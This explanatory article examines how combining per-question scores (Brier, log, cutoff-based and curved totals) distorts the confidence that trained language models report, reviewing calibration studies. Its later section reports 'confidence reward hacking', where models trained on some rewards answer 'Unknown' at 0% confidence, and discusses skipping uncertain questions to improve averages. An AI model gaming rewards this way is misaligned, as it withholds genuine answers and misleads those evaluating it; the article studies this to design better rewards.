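# How combining per-question scores shapes the confidence a language model learns to report

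## Confidence reports, proper scores and the step where scores are combined

A language model can attach a probability to each answer it gives, such as "Canberra, 95%". These probabilities are useful if a reader can rely on the 95% answers and double-check the 60% ones. To train a model to state good probabilities, or to compare two models, developers score each probability against whether the answer was right, then combine the scores from many questions into one number. How the scores are combined can change which probabilities score best overall.

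Suppose a model answers ten questions and reports 90% confidence in five of its answers, 60% in three and 30% in two. Each answer scores 1 minus the squared difference between the reported confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Stated probability | Answers | Right | Score if right | Score if wrong | Subtotal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 4.15 |
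| 60% | 3 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 2.32 |
| 30% | 2 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 1.82 |

The sum is 8.29, the average is 0.829, and the worst single score is 0.19. The model would pass an exam with a pass mark of 8 but fail one with a pass mark of 8.5. Each of these rules for turning ten scores into one number is an aggregate, and they don't all favor the same confidence reports. If the model had stated 60% instead of 90% on the first five answers, the sum would have dropped to 8.14, but the worst score would have risen from 0.19 to 0.64.

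Per-question scores are usually averaged. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes ranking forecasters by average score as the normal practice, and *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a recent test of language models, gives a mean score for each model.

### Beliefs, reports and proper scores

The belief, p, is the probability, given the model's information, that its answer is right or, in forecasting, that an event will happen. The report, r, is the probability the model states, which can differ from p.

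"Belief" needs explaining here, because once the model has written "Canberra" the answer is either right or wrong. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in a footnote to *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain about a settled fact. One can read p as the share of questions the model answers correctly among all those that look to it just like this one.

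A model can also report its belief honestly and still forecast poorly. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search news archives and forecast events, and they split its shortfall into two parts. The information gap is the difference between the forecast that all the available evidence supports and the forecast that the evidence the model found supports. The reporting gap is the difference between that second forecast and the number the model states. A poorly chosen way of combining scores can create a reporting gap even when the search was perfect.

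The score in the table is the Brier score. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. (Many papers use the squared gap itself, the Brier loss, for which lower is better.) Two lines of algebra show why his choice works. With belief p and report r, the expected score is

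p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²]
= 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

The report r appears only in the last term, a penalty that is zero exactly when r = p. If the belief is 70%, an honest report scores 0.79 on average, while reports of 50% and 90% both score 0.75.

A score is proper if its expected value is highest when the report r equals the belief p, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The Brier score is strictly proper. So is the log score, which is ln r for a right answer and ln(1 − r) for a wrong one. Its expected value, p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), has slope p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is zero only at r = p. At a belief of 70%, reporting 50% lowers the expected Brier score by the same amount as reporting 90%, compared with reporting 70%, while the expected log score falls by 0.08 for the first and 0.15 for the second. As r approaches 100% on a wrong answer, the log score falls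 without limit. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model on the log score, therefore clipped reports slightly short of 0 and 1.

A proper score need not be strictly proper. A score that only checks whether the report fell on the correct side of 50% is proper, but *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out that it cannot distinguish between forecasts on the same side. With a belief of 70%, reports of 51% and 99% do as well as the honest report. Other scores are improper, including one that gives r for a right answer and 1 − r for a wrong one, though it sounds fair. Its expected value is (1 − p) + r(2p − 1), which rises with r for any belief p above one half, so the best report is 100%. Gneiting and Raftery warn against the analogous score for continuous quantities, which is improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

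### Calibrated reports can be empty

A model's confidence reports are calibrated if 70% of the answers it marks 70% are right, and likewise for every other value. A model can be calibrated even when its reports give almost no information about which answers are right, so calibration isn't the whole goal, though people sometimes treat it that way.

If a model has calibrated beliefs of 90% on half of its questions and 30% on the other half, it gets 60% right overall. If it reports those beliefs, its reports are calibrated and its expected Brier score is 0.85. If it reports 60% every time, its reports are still calibrated, but its expected score drops to 0.76 and a reader can no longer tell which answers are more likely to be right. The 0.09 difference equals the variance of the beliefs.

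In Waghmare and Ziegel's general form of this accounting, expected loss equals miscalibration, minus discrimination (how well the reports sort cases), plus the uncertainty inherent in the questions. The Brier loss is 0 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.15 for the honest model and 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 for the constant one. Checks of calibration alone do not measure discrimination. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery simulated 10,000 forecasts in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (2007) and found that a standard calibration plot looked the same for an ideal forecaster as for one that ignored current conditions and always issued the long-run distribution. They recommended seeking the most concentrated forecasts that are still calibrated.

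Language models show the same pattern. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared the confidence that five small models put into words with the agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. On 842 questions, the verbal confidence had the smaller calibration error, but it stayed close to the base rate. Once calibrated, it never exceeded 50% in nine of the ten combinations of model and question type. Agreement among samples carried information that the stated confidence left out, since it discriminated about twice as well (0.064 against 0.032) and had the lower Brier loss (0.147 against 0.171).

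Constant reports can also be miscalibrated. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a language model that runs on users' own devices. The model's stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8% and distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Neither study traces the flat reports to a particular way of combining scores. A model may report a constant because its training favored one, or because it never learned to put its uncertainty into words.

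### Hedging, extremizing and pooling

The distortion map describes how an aggregate changes which report is best. It takes each belief p to the report r with the highest expected reward. For a plain sum of Brier scores, the map is r = p, which is honest reporting. With other aggregates, the map can differ from honest reporting in three ways.

Hedging means reporting a probability closer to 50% than one believes. Shrinking every distance from 50% by two fifths turns a belief of 90% into a report of 74%, and 60% into 56%. Extremizing means reporting a probability closer to 0% or 100% than one believes. Squaring the odds turns a belief of 70% (7 to 3) into a report of about 84% (49 to 9). Pooling means giving the same report for different beliefs. The straight-line payment above both extremizes and pools, since it turns every belief above 50% into a report of 100%.

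A reader who knows the map can undo the hedging in this example by stretching the distances back, and the extremizing by taking the square root of the odds. Both maps are strictly increasing, so each report corresponds to exactly one belief. Pooling can't be undone, because it gives different beliefs the same report. If the model reports "100%" both at a belief of 55% and at a belief of 95%, a reader can't tell from the report which belief it came from. The best a reader can do is replace "100%" with the share of those answers that were right. This can remove what *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, calls calibration loss, but not refinement loss, which comes from giving the same probability to cases that turn out differently.

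In practice the two are harder to separate, because a model that states whole percentages has only 101 possible reports and so always pools some beliefs. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) proved in *ConfTuner* that a version of the Brier loss adapted to such a scale is lowest when the model always states the nearest available value, so a belief of 66.7% becomes "67%". This rounding is harmless, but on the scale from 0 to 10 that Bani-Harouni and colleagues used, beliefs of 66% and 74% both become 7, which is slightly worse. A map that squeezes all beliefs into the range from 48% to 52% is reversible in theory, but with whole percentages it leaves only five distinct reports. Undoing a distortion also gets harder if the best report on one question depends on the model's beliefs about the others, as it can when the aggregate is computed on the set as a whole, because the reader then needs to know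 the set as well as the report.

### What "incentive" means when the forecaster is a trained model

The theory of proper scores developed around human forecasters, who might deliberately report numbers that differ from their beliefs. Scores can shape a language model's reports during training without the model intending anything. In policy-gradient reinforcement learning, the usual way to train on such scores, the model produces outputs for a prompt and a program scores them. An update to the model's parameters then makes the higher-scoring outputs more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely (Stanford course slides, 2026).

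Suppose that on questions where its belief is 70%, a model wavers between saying "70%" and saying "90%". When the answer is right, "90%" earns 0.99 and "70%" earns 0.91, so the update pushes toward "90%" by 0.08. When the answer is wrong, "90%" earns 0.19 and "70%" earns 0.51, so the update pushes toward "70%" by 0.32. Over ten such questions, seven right answers push toward "90%" by a total of 0.56, and three wrong answers push toward "70%" by a total of 0.96. The net push is toward the honest report, even though "90%" scores higher on most of the questions. This depends on the pushes differing in size, so any rule that made them all equally strong would favor "90%", seven to three.

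An incentive here is the average direction in which the updates push the model. It reflects what the objective rewards and leaves open what the model wants, if it wants anything. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which concerns this family of training methods, uses "reward optimizer" only for an agent that would reliably choose getting the reward without the task being done over having the task done without getting the reward. The arithmetic above does not assume that the model is such an agent.

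Making honest reports optimal also does not guarantee that a model learns to give them. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus the Brier loss of its stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being correct, an honest report earns p² on average, so the reward also favors the answer most likely to be right. On the question set used in training, the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers with similar reports) was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for training on correctness alone. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively. On six other question sets, the calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46. Honest reports were optimal under the reward in every case, but the model came close to them mainly on the kind of question it had practiced.

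### Expected scores or realized ones, and over which randomness

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) writes the standard training objective as the expected reward over questions and the model's outputs. Expectations are linear, so the order of averaging doesn't matter. Most other aggregates include a nonlinear step, such as a square, a minimum, a threshold or division by a spread. Whether honest reporting remains optimal after that step depends first on whether the step is applied to expected scores or realized ones.

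Squaring makes a simple test. Take one question and square its expected Brier score. The score is never negative, so squaring leaves the order of the reports unchanged and r = p is still best. Now square the realized score first and take the expectation afterwards:

p[1 − (1 − r)²]² + (1 − p)[1 − r²]²

For a belief p between one third and two thirds, the best report is r = 3p − 1, so a belief of 60% is best reported as 80%. Above two thirds the best report is 100%, and below one third it is 0%. The same square had no effect on the expected score, but here it pushes reports in the middle range away from 50% and gives all beliefs at each end the same report.

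It also matters what the expectation runs over. In the ten-question case, three things could have been different. The answers given with 90% confidence could have been right or wrong in another pattern (outcomes). The questions themselves could have been harder or easier ones (questions). And the same model, run again on the same question, could have reported 80% instead of 90% (its own samples). A nonlinear step can come after averaging over one of these and before averaging over another. This is easy to overlook in training, because a question in a training set usually has a known answer. Averaging a thousand sampled reports on an event that has already happened smooths out the variation in the model's reports, but all of them are scored against the same outcome.

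The training method GRPO divides each reward by the spread of rewards among the outputs sampled for the same prompt. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), with right-or-wrong rewards and many samples, this division amounts to maximizing a curved function of each prompt's expected success rate. The function gives extra weight to the easiest and hardest prompts, but a higher success rate on any single prompt still raises the objective. Ye and colleagues studied the same division for probability forecasts, where every sampled report on an event is scored against the same outcome. The spread then depends on which outcome occurred, so the division reweights the outcomes before the scores are averaged over them. Unless the spread is equal for all outcomes, the updates push toward a probability other than the model's belief.

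## Sums and averages: why they keep honest reports optimal, and what can still go wrong

A plain sum has no nonlinear step, so the complications of squaring or dividing do not arise. Suppose a model answers n questions with beliefs p₁ to pₙ and reports r₁ to rₙ, and question i carries a fixed positive weight wᵢ. Write S(r, p) for the expected score of report r at belief p. The expected total is

w₁S(r₁, p₁) + w₂S(r₂, p₂) + … + wₙS(rₙ, pₙ)

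Each report appears in exactly one term. If the score is strictly proper, each term is highest only at rᵢ = pᵢ, so honest reports on every question give the highest total. The total is a sum when the weights are 1 and an average when they are 1/n.

Honest reports remain optimal even when the outcomes are not independent, because the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations however the parts are related. Suppose two questions depend on the same fact, so that the model gets both right or both wrong, and it believes each answer is 70% likely to be right. With honest reports, its total Brier score is 1.82 with probability 70% and 1.02 with probability 30%, which averages 1.58. If the two outcomes were independent, the total could also be 1.42, but the average would still be 1.58. Correlation changes only the spread of the total, which matters for other aggregates, such as pass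 marks.

### From one cutoff to the Brier score

Many tests never ask for a probability. They let the model answer or say "I don't know", and the choice gives away something about its belief. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose writing the scoring rule into the prompt. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence cutoff. At belief p, answering earns on average

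p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is above t. Cutoffs of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90% correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. (The preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), misprints the penalty at 75% as 2.) A cutoff of 0% is ordinary accuracy, under which any guess with a chance of being right beats admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks that the preprint reviews, nine give no credit for "I don't know".

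In the preprint, a model is behaviorally calibrated if, at every stated cutoff, it answers when its chance of being right exceeds the cutoff and abstains otherwise. But its response at one cutoff shows only whether its belief exceeds that cutoff. At t = 75%, a model with a belief of 76% and one with a belief of 99% both answer. The four cutoffs above only sort beliefs into four bands.

Averaging over all cutoffs recovers the whole belief. It helps to shift the scale so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and abstaining t, which leaves the choice at each cutoff unchanged. Let the model state r once, and let a program answer for it at every cutoff up to r and abstain at every cutoff above r. With all cutoffs from 0 to 1 weighted equally, the average is

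right answer: r + ∫ᵣ¹ t dt = 1 − (1 − r)²/2
wrong answer: 0 + ∫ᵣ¹ t dt = ½ − r²/2

This is half the Brier score plus half a point for being right. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same integral on a scale from −1 to 1.

The integral also explains why the Brier penalty is a square. Suppose the belief is 70% and the report is 90%. The program then makes the wrong choice only at cutoffs between 70% and 90%, where it answers although abstaining would score higher on average. At cutoff t, this mistake lowers the expected score by t − 0.7. Integrating this loss from 0.7 to 0.9 gives 0.02, half the squared gap. The loss grows with the square of the gap because a larger gap both widens the range of mishandled cutoffs and increases the largest loss within that range.

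Weighting the cutoffs unequally gives other proper scores, which are strictly proper if no range of cutoffs has zero weight. Wu and colleagues obtained a clipped log score from weights proportional to 1/[t(1 − t)], which put most of the emphasis on cutoffs near 0% and 100%.

### Do models follow a stated cutoff?

Kalai and colleagues tested four models from late 2025 or earlier (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. With a penalty of 1 for errors, stating the scoring rule in the prompt raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. With one exception, the models also abstained more as the confidence cutoff rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four averaged below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Models could get these scores either by ignoring the cutoff or by following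 it while overrating their own answers, so the cause is unclear from the scores alone.

Other work suggests that models have a usable sense of confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) first measured GPT-4o's confidence on multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain, then offered that option without specifying a confidence cutoff. In 1,000 trials, the confidence measured earlier predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as question difficulty or the other predictors tried.

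Tying that confidence to a stated number is harder. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) surveys several attempts. In RiskEval, Wang and colleagues found that abstention hardly changed as the stated penalty rose, and that scores improved when the experimenters afterwards applied the cutoff to the model's stated confidence. In I-CALM, Zong and colleagues found that models responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. A model that maximized its expected score would treat the two as interchangeable, because a penalty of L for errors gives the same cutoff as a reward of L/(1 + L) for abstaining.

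Training on stated cutoffs has not reliably solved this. Wu and colleagues drew a random cutoff for each training question, wrote it into the prompt and rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model by the matching rule. The cutoff barely affected when the model refused, and the model refused too often even at t = 0, where refusing never increases the reward. Mohamadi and colleagues, covered in the same survey, also found that a single model trained on many penalties responded only weakly to them. But when they trained a separate model for each penalty, those models did better than an externally applied cutoff at high penalties.

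Wu and colleagues had more success when the model stated a confidence and a program applied the cutoffs. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, this version had a calibration error of 0.18 and an accuracy of 39.5%, compared with 0.56 and 36.1% for the same model trained on correctness alone. The improvement in calibration carried over only partly to SimpleQA, where the model got about 6% of questions right. Its calibration error there fell from 0.82 before training to 0.46, which is still very large.

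### Weights that depend on the outcome

The additivity proof holds the weights fixed. Suppose instead that a forecast gets weight a if the event happens and weight b if it does not. The expected Brier loss is then

a p(1 − r)² + b(1 − p)r²

which is lowest at r = ap/[ap + b(1 − p)]. The best report has the odds of the belief multiplied by a/b. If the weight is twice as large when the event happens, a belief of 60% (odds of 3 to 2) is best reported as 75% (3 to 1). The same formula holds for every strictly proper score, since reweighting the outcomes has the same effect as changing their probabilities. This map is reversible for anyone who knows the two weights.

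Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found weights of this kind on Good Judgment Open and related forecasting sites. The sites averaged a forecaster's Brier loss over the time a question stayed open, and a question closed as soon as its event happened. An early forecast therefore made up most of the average if the event came soon, but only a small part if it never came. In one of their examples, an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of the time the question is scheduled to be open, and no chance afterwards. Reporting an honest 60% gives an expected loss of 0.168, while reporting 75% lowers it to 0.150.

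The distortion grows as the window shrinks. For an event with a 10% chance of happening in the first two weeks of a year, and none after that, the best report is 74%. For an event with a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, it is 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86% for this last case, but their calculation has 1 where the belief of 0.01 belongs.)

They also tested extremizing directly, on an event with a 25% chance of happening on each of four days. The table compares their two sets of forecasts with the set that minimizes the sites' loss. The last column uses weights fixed by the question's planned length.

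| Forecasts on days 1 to 4 | Expected loss, sites' weights | Expected loss, fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: 68%, 58%, 44%, 25% | 0.193 | 0.154 |
| Extremized: 80%, 65%, 35%, 20% | 0.182 | 0.160 |
| Best under the sites' weights: 84%, 68%, 48%, 25% | 0.178 | 0.163 |

(Sempere and Lawsen list the first extremized forecast as 75%, but their totals match 80%. With 75%, the loss under the sites' weights would be 0.185.)

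Extremizing lowers the loss here, but the last row shows that the weights reward a slightly different adjustment, which is to raise every forecast before the final day toward the outcome that closes the question early. Extremizing helps because the first two forecasts are above 50%, so moving them away from 50% also raises them. On the third day it moves the forecast the wrong way.

The fix is to weight each day by its share of the question's planned duration, even if the question closes early. Good Judgment Inc, which runs the site, told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew of the problem. The company had raised it during the forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, but the other participants had voted against correcting it. A benchmark that asks a language model for daily forecasts and averages them over the days each question stays open would have the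 same flaw.

### Averages over questions the model chooses

If a model may skip questions and the average covers only those it answers, honest reports remain optimal on the answered questions, but the model can improve its average by skipping the uncertain ones. An honest report at belief p has an expected Brier loss of p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. Sempere and Lawsen apply this to a forecaster whose average loss so far is, say, 0.16. Since 0.16 = 0.2 × 0.8, answering any question with a belief between 20% and 80% raises the expected average, even if the forecaster knows the exact probability. A report between 40% and 60% raises the average whatever happens, because even the better outcome gives a loss above 0.16.

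The choice of denominator can change which model ranks first. On SimpleQA with no rule stated, Kalai and colleagues measured 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong for OpenAI's o4-mini, and 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong for its GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer the rest. o4-mini is more accurate over all questions, but GPT-5-mini leads by 43% to 21% over the questions each model attempted. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini was also slightly ahead over all questions, at 21.8% to 20.2%. Averaging over attempted questions alone would not be a safe fix, because a model could then rank first by answering only the question it is surest of.

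A sum can create the opposite incentive. Some forecasting sites add up relative scores, where each score is a forecaster's Brier loss minus the average loss of the other forecasters. Because Brier loss is a convex function of the report, the loss of the crowd's average forecast is never larger than the average loss of its members. Sempere and Lawsen point out that a forecaster who knows nothing about a question therefore does better by copying the crowd than by skipping the question. The sum rewards forecasters for answering every question, even when they copy forecasts and add no information.

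### When the model also chooses the answer

The additivity proof also takes the beliefs as given. That fits forecasting, where the event is fixed in advance, but a model that writes its own answer can change the probability p that the answer is correct by writing a different one. An honest report of p has an expected Brier score of 1 − p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0 or 1. On a hard question, it is much easier to be sure of being wrong than of being right, so a model can get a perfect Brier score every time by writing "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

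RLCR, the reward used by Damani and colleagues, removes this incentive by giving an extra point for a correct answer. An honest report then earns p², so the best response, as their theorem states, is the answer most likely to be right, stated with its honest probability. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the matching loss as strictly proper for the pair of the most likely answer and its probability.

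Damani and colleagues also trained on mathematics problems, where the calibration error was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with a reward for correctness alone. They then compared RLCR with an alternative that needs more compute, a second full-sized model trained only to judge the first model's answers. On the factual questions used in training, the calibration error was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.07 with the second model. On other question sets, it was 0.21 with RLCR and 0.24 with the second model. In these tests, having one model both answer questions and judge its answers did not worsen calibration.

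If the reward counts the Brier loss k times, an honest report earns p − kp(1 − p) on average. With k = 2 this equals p(2p − 1), which is negative for beliefs between 0% and 50%, while a surely wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero. The model then does best by giving such an answer whenever it has less than an even chance of being right. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking.

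They also worked out exactly which rewards prevent it. Let f(r) be the reward for a right answer at stated confidence r, and g(r) the reward for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, an honest report earns V(p) = pf(p) + (1 − p)g(p) on average. When the pair is proper, the slope of V is f(p) − g(p), because a small change in the report has no first-order effect at the optimum. Raising the chance of being right therefore always raises the expected reward if a right answer earns more than a wrong one at the same stated confidence. RLCR meets this condition at every confidence above 0%. At a stated confidence of 10%, for example, a right answer earns 0.19 and a wrong one −0.01. With k = 2, the condition fails at that confidence, because a right answer earns −0.62 and a wrong one −0.02.

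The log score fails more badly. Its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 0%, so no fixed bonus for correctness can outweigh it. With a bonus of 1, giving up scores better on average than answering honestly whenever the model's belief that its answer is right is below about 65%. Damani and colleagues had already noted that their theorem needs a bounded score, so it does not extend to the log score.

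Tan and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on each reward and measured accuracy by difficulty. HotpotQA-Modified contains factual questions with some of the supporting documents removed, and the other two sets contain mathematics problems.

| Reward | Big-Math, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
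| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus log score | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness minus 2 × Brier loss | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus Brier loss (RLCR) | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |

The HotpotQA-Modified columns fit the theory well. With the Brier loss counted twice, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, where more beliefs lie below 50%. In the final training step, some responses read "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The mathematics columns are harder to explain. The same reward wiped out accuracy on DeepMath but barely reduced it on Big-Math, although the model got only a third of the hard Big-Math problems right. Evidently, a model with an incentive to give up does not always learn to do so, and Tan and colleagues leave open when it will.

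Shrinking the log score also worked. With the log score multiplied by 1/ln 202 (about 0.19), giving up had a higher expected reward only when the model put its chance of being right below about half a percent. Accuracy on the hard DeepMath problems was 42.6%, as good as with a reward for correctness alone.

### Proper scores that make different errors cheap

Two strictly proper scores, such as the Brier and log scores, can penalize the same misreport by different amounts. At a belief of 70%, RLCR gives a penalty of 0.04 for reporting either 90% or 50%. Tan and colleagues built a range of rewards that penalize overconfidence and underconfidence unequally while keeping honest reports optimal and giving no incentive to answer wrongly. One near the underconfident end, which they call the Brier-log hybrid, gives a penalty of 0.13 for reporting 90% and 0.05 for reporting 50%. For one on the overconfident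 side, the penalties are 0.028 for reporting 90% and 0.033 for reporting 50%.

The tilt comes from how each reward weights the cutoffs. A report above the belief leads to answering at the cutoffs between the two, where abstaining would be better, and a report below the belief leads to abstaining where answering would be better. A reward that puts more weight on high cutoffs therefore penalizes overconfidence more. On the scale where abstaining earns t, RLCR weights all cutoffs equally, and the hybrid weights them by 1/(1 − t), which rises steeply toward 100%. The rewards that favor overconfidence have weights that fall as t rises. The extreme case is the reward for correctness alone, which puts all its weight at t = 0 and so does not constrain the stated confidence.

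Tan and colleagues trained three small models on these rewards and found that the tilt made a difference, which it would not if training always reached the optimum. Rewards nearer the overconfident end generally produced models whose average confidence was higher relative to their accuracy. The exception was Qwen 3 on DeepMath, where many badly formatted answers distorted the accuracy figures.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, made the comparison with a much larger model and real events. They trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, that differed only in the score used as the reward. The yes-or-no questions came from news between July 2024 and January 2026, with 7,076 for training and 965 held out for testing. The model saw only articles published before the forecast date. For each training question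 it produced eight forecasts, and the update favored those that scored above the average of the eight. To keep the proper score's incentives intact, Turtel and colleagues did not divide by the spread of the eight scores. Training ran for 200 steps. At test time the model gave five forecasts per question, and all of them counted.

Besides the log and Brier scores, they used the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √[r² + (1 − r)²], and two scores defined by their weights on the cutoffs. Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low cutoffs, and Beta(8,8) puts most near 50%. In the table, lower calibration error and Brier loss are better. Ranking quality is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not.

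| Score used in training | Calibration error | Brier loss | Mean log score | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.043 | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.741 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.045 | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.737 |
| Spherical | 0.054 | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.735 |
| Brier | 0.057 | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.751 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.095 | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.737 |
| None (before training) | 0.110 | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.725 |

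Training with each score improved on the untrained model, but the calibration error after training with Beta(8,8) was more than twice that after training with the log score. A possible reason is that about 97% of the weight of Beta(8,8) lies on cutoffs between 25% and 75%, while only 28.5% of the test events happened, so many honest forecasts should be low. For an event with a 5% chance, reporting 20% lowers the expected score by at most 0.0006 under Beta(8,8), compared with 0.011 when the cutoffs have equal weight. Beta(8,8) is still strictly proper, but its expected score is almost flat in that region, and 200 steps of noisy updates may not be enough to find the maximum.

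Models with similar Brier losses also made different kinds of error. Turtel and colleagues split the improvement over the untrained model into less systematic bias, more information about the outcomes and less random noise. They estimated that the model trained on the Brier score gained the most from information, while the model trained on the log score had the least noise. Noise matters less to an operator who averages many forecasts than to someone who acts on a single one.

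The main comparison rests on one training run per score, so chance could account for some of the differences. The runs also used very different amounts of computation, since the Beta(8,8) model wrote about 2,700 tokens per response and the spherical one about 360. Turtel and colleagues repeated only the log and Brier runs, with three random seeds each, so the most striking result, from Beta(8,8), rests on a single run. In the repeated runs, the log and Brier error profiles still differed, but the small differences in overall performance varied with the seed.

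## When the reward is a curved function of the total score

When the reward is the plain sum of the scores, each point adds the same amount, however many points the model already has. A developer could instead reward a curved function of the total. With a concave function, such as the square root, each further point adds less to the reward than the one before, and with a convex function, such as the square, each adds more. The expected reward then depends on the spread of the total as well as its average, and the model's reported confidences affect that spread.

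*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives an example in which a forecaster earns 100 times the Brier score and believes a project has a 75% chance of success. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, which averages 81.25. A report of 50% pays 75 either way. The honest report is better if the reward is the payment itself, but the certain 75 is worth more if the reward is a sufficiently concave function of the payment.

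### The value of one more point

Write T for the total score and F(T) for the reward, where F is smooth and increasing. Take one question with belief p and report r. It scores S₁(r) if the event happens and S₀(r) if it does not, and the other questions add R points. The expected reward is

p · E[F(S₁(r) + R) | event] + (1 − p) · E[F(S₀(r) + R) | no event]

At the best report, provided it lies strictly between 0 and 1, the slope in r is zero:

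p · W₁ · S₁′(r) + (1 − p) · W₀ · S₀′(r) = 0

Here W₁ is the expected slope of F, the average value of one more point, when the event happens, and W₀ is the same when it does not. Since the score is proper, a forecaster whose belief was exactly r would maximize the plain expected score by reporting r, so r · S₁′(r) + (1 − r) · S₀′(r) = 0. Combining the two equations removes the slopes of the score:

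r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) · W₁/W₀

The odds of the best report are the odds of the belief times W₁/W₀, the ratio of the two marginal values. The same formula applied to the forecasting sites that averaged over a question's open days, but there the weights for the two outcomes were fixed. Here they depend on the report itself, so one usually has to solve the equation numerically. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012) derive the single-question version in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*. We can check the formula against the squared Brier score from the first section. With F(T) = T² and no other questions, W₁/W₀ is [1 − (1 − r)²]/[1 − r²], and the equation reduces to r = 3p − 1, the result found there.

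The ratio determines the direction of the distortion. Suppose p is above 50%, the score treats the two outcomes alike, and the other questions are independent of this one. For any report above 50%, the question's score is higher if the event happens. A concave F makes each extra point add less reward when the total is high, so W₁ is smaller than W₀ and the report has lower odds than the belief. The report stays above 50%, because below 50% the score would be lower if the event happened, making W₁ larger than W₀. Concave functions therefore cause hedging, while convex functions make W₁ larger than W₀ and cause extremizing.

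Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, recounts that Winkler and Murphy illustrated both directions in 1970 for the quadratic score, a rescaled Brier score. According to *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, Winkler had suggested in 1969 that a proper score could be adjusted to a forecaster's known curve. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller later proved the hedging direction for any smooth concave curve and a broad class of symmetric proper scores. They also showed that a more sharply bent curve always brings the report closer to 50%.

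### Exponential curves and temperature scaling

The exponential curve gives the simplest formulas. For a positive risk parameter θ, the reward is −e^(−θT), which is concave. For a negative θ it is e^(−θT), which is convex. Economists use this curve to model constant aversion to risk, and some reinforcement-learning algorithms optimize it too. Its expected value can be converted back into points as

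−(1/θ) ln E[e^(−θT)]

This is the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed total worth as much as the uncertain one. For small θ it is close to the mean of T minus θ/2 times the variance of T, and it approaches the mean as θ approaches 0.

The slope of the curve is proportional to e^(−θT), and e^(−θ(S + R)) splits into e^(−θS) times e^(−θR). If the other questions are independent of this one, the factor for R is the same in W₁ and W₀ and cancels. That leaves

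W₁/W₀ = e^(−θ[S₁(r) − S₀(r)])

The same distortion map applies to every question in a set of any size, because the map does not depend on the number of other questions or on the model's beliefs about them.

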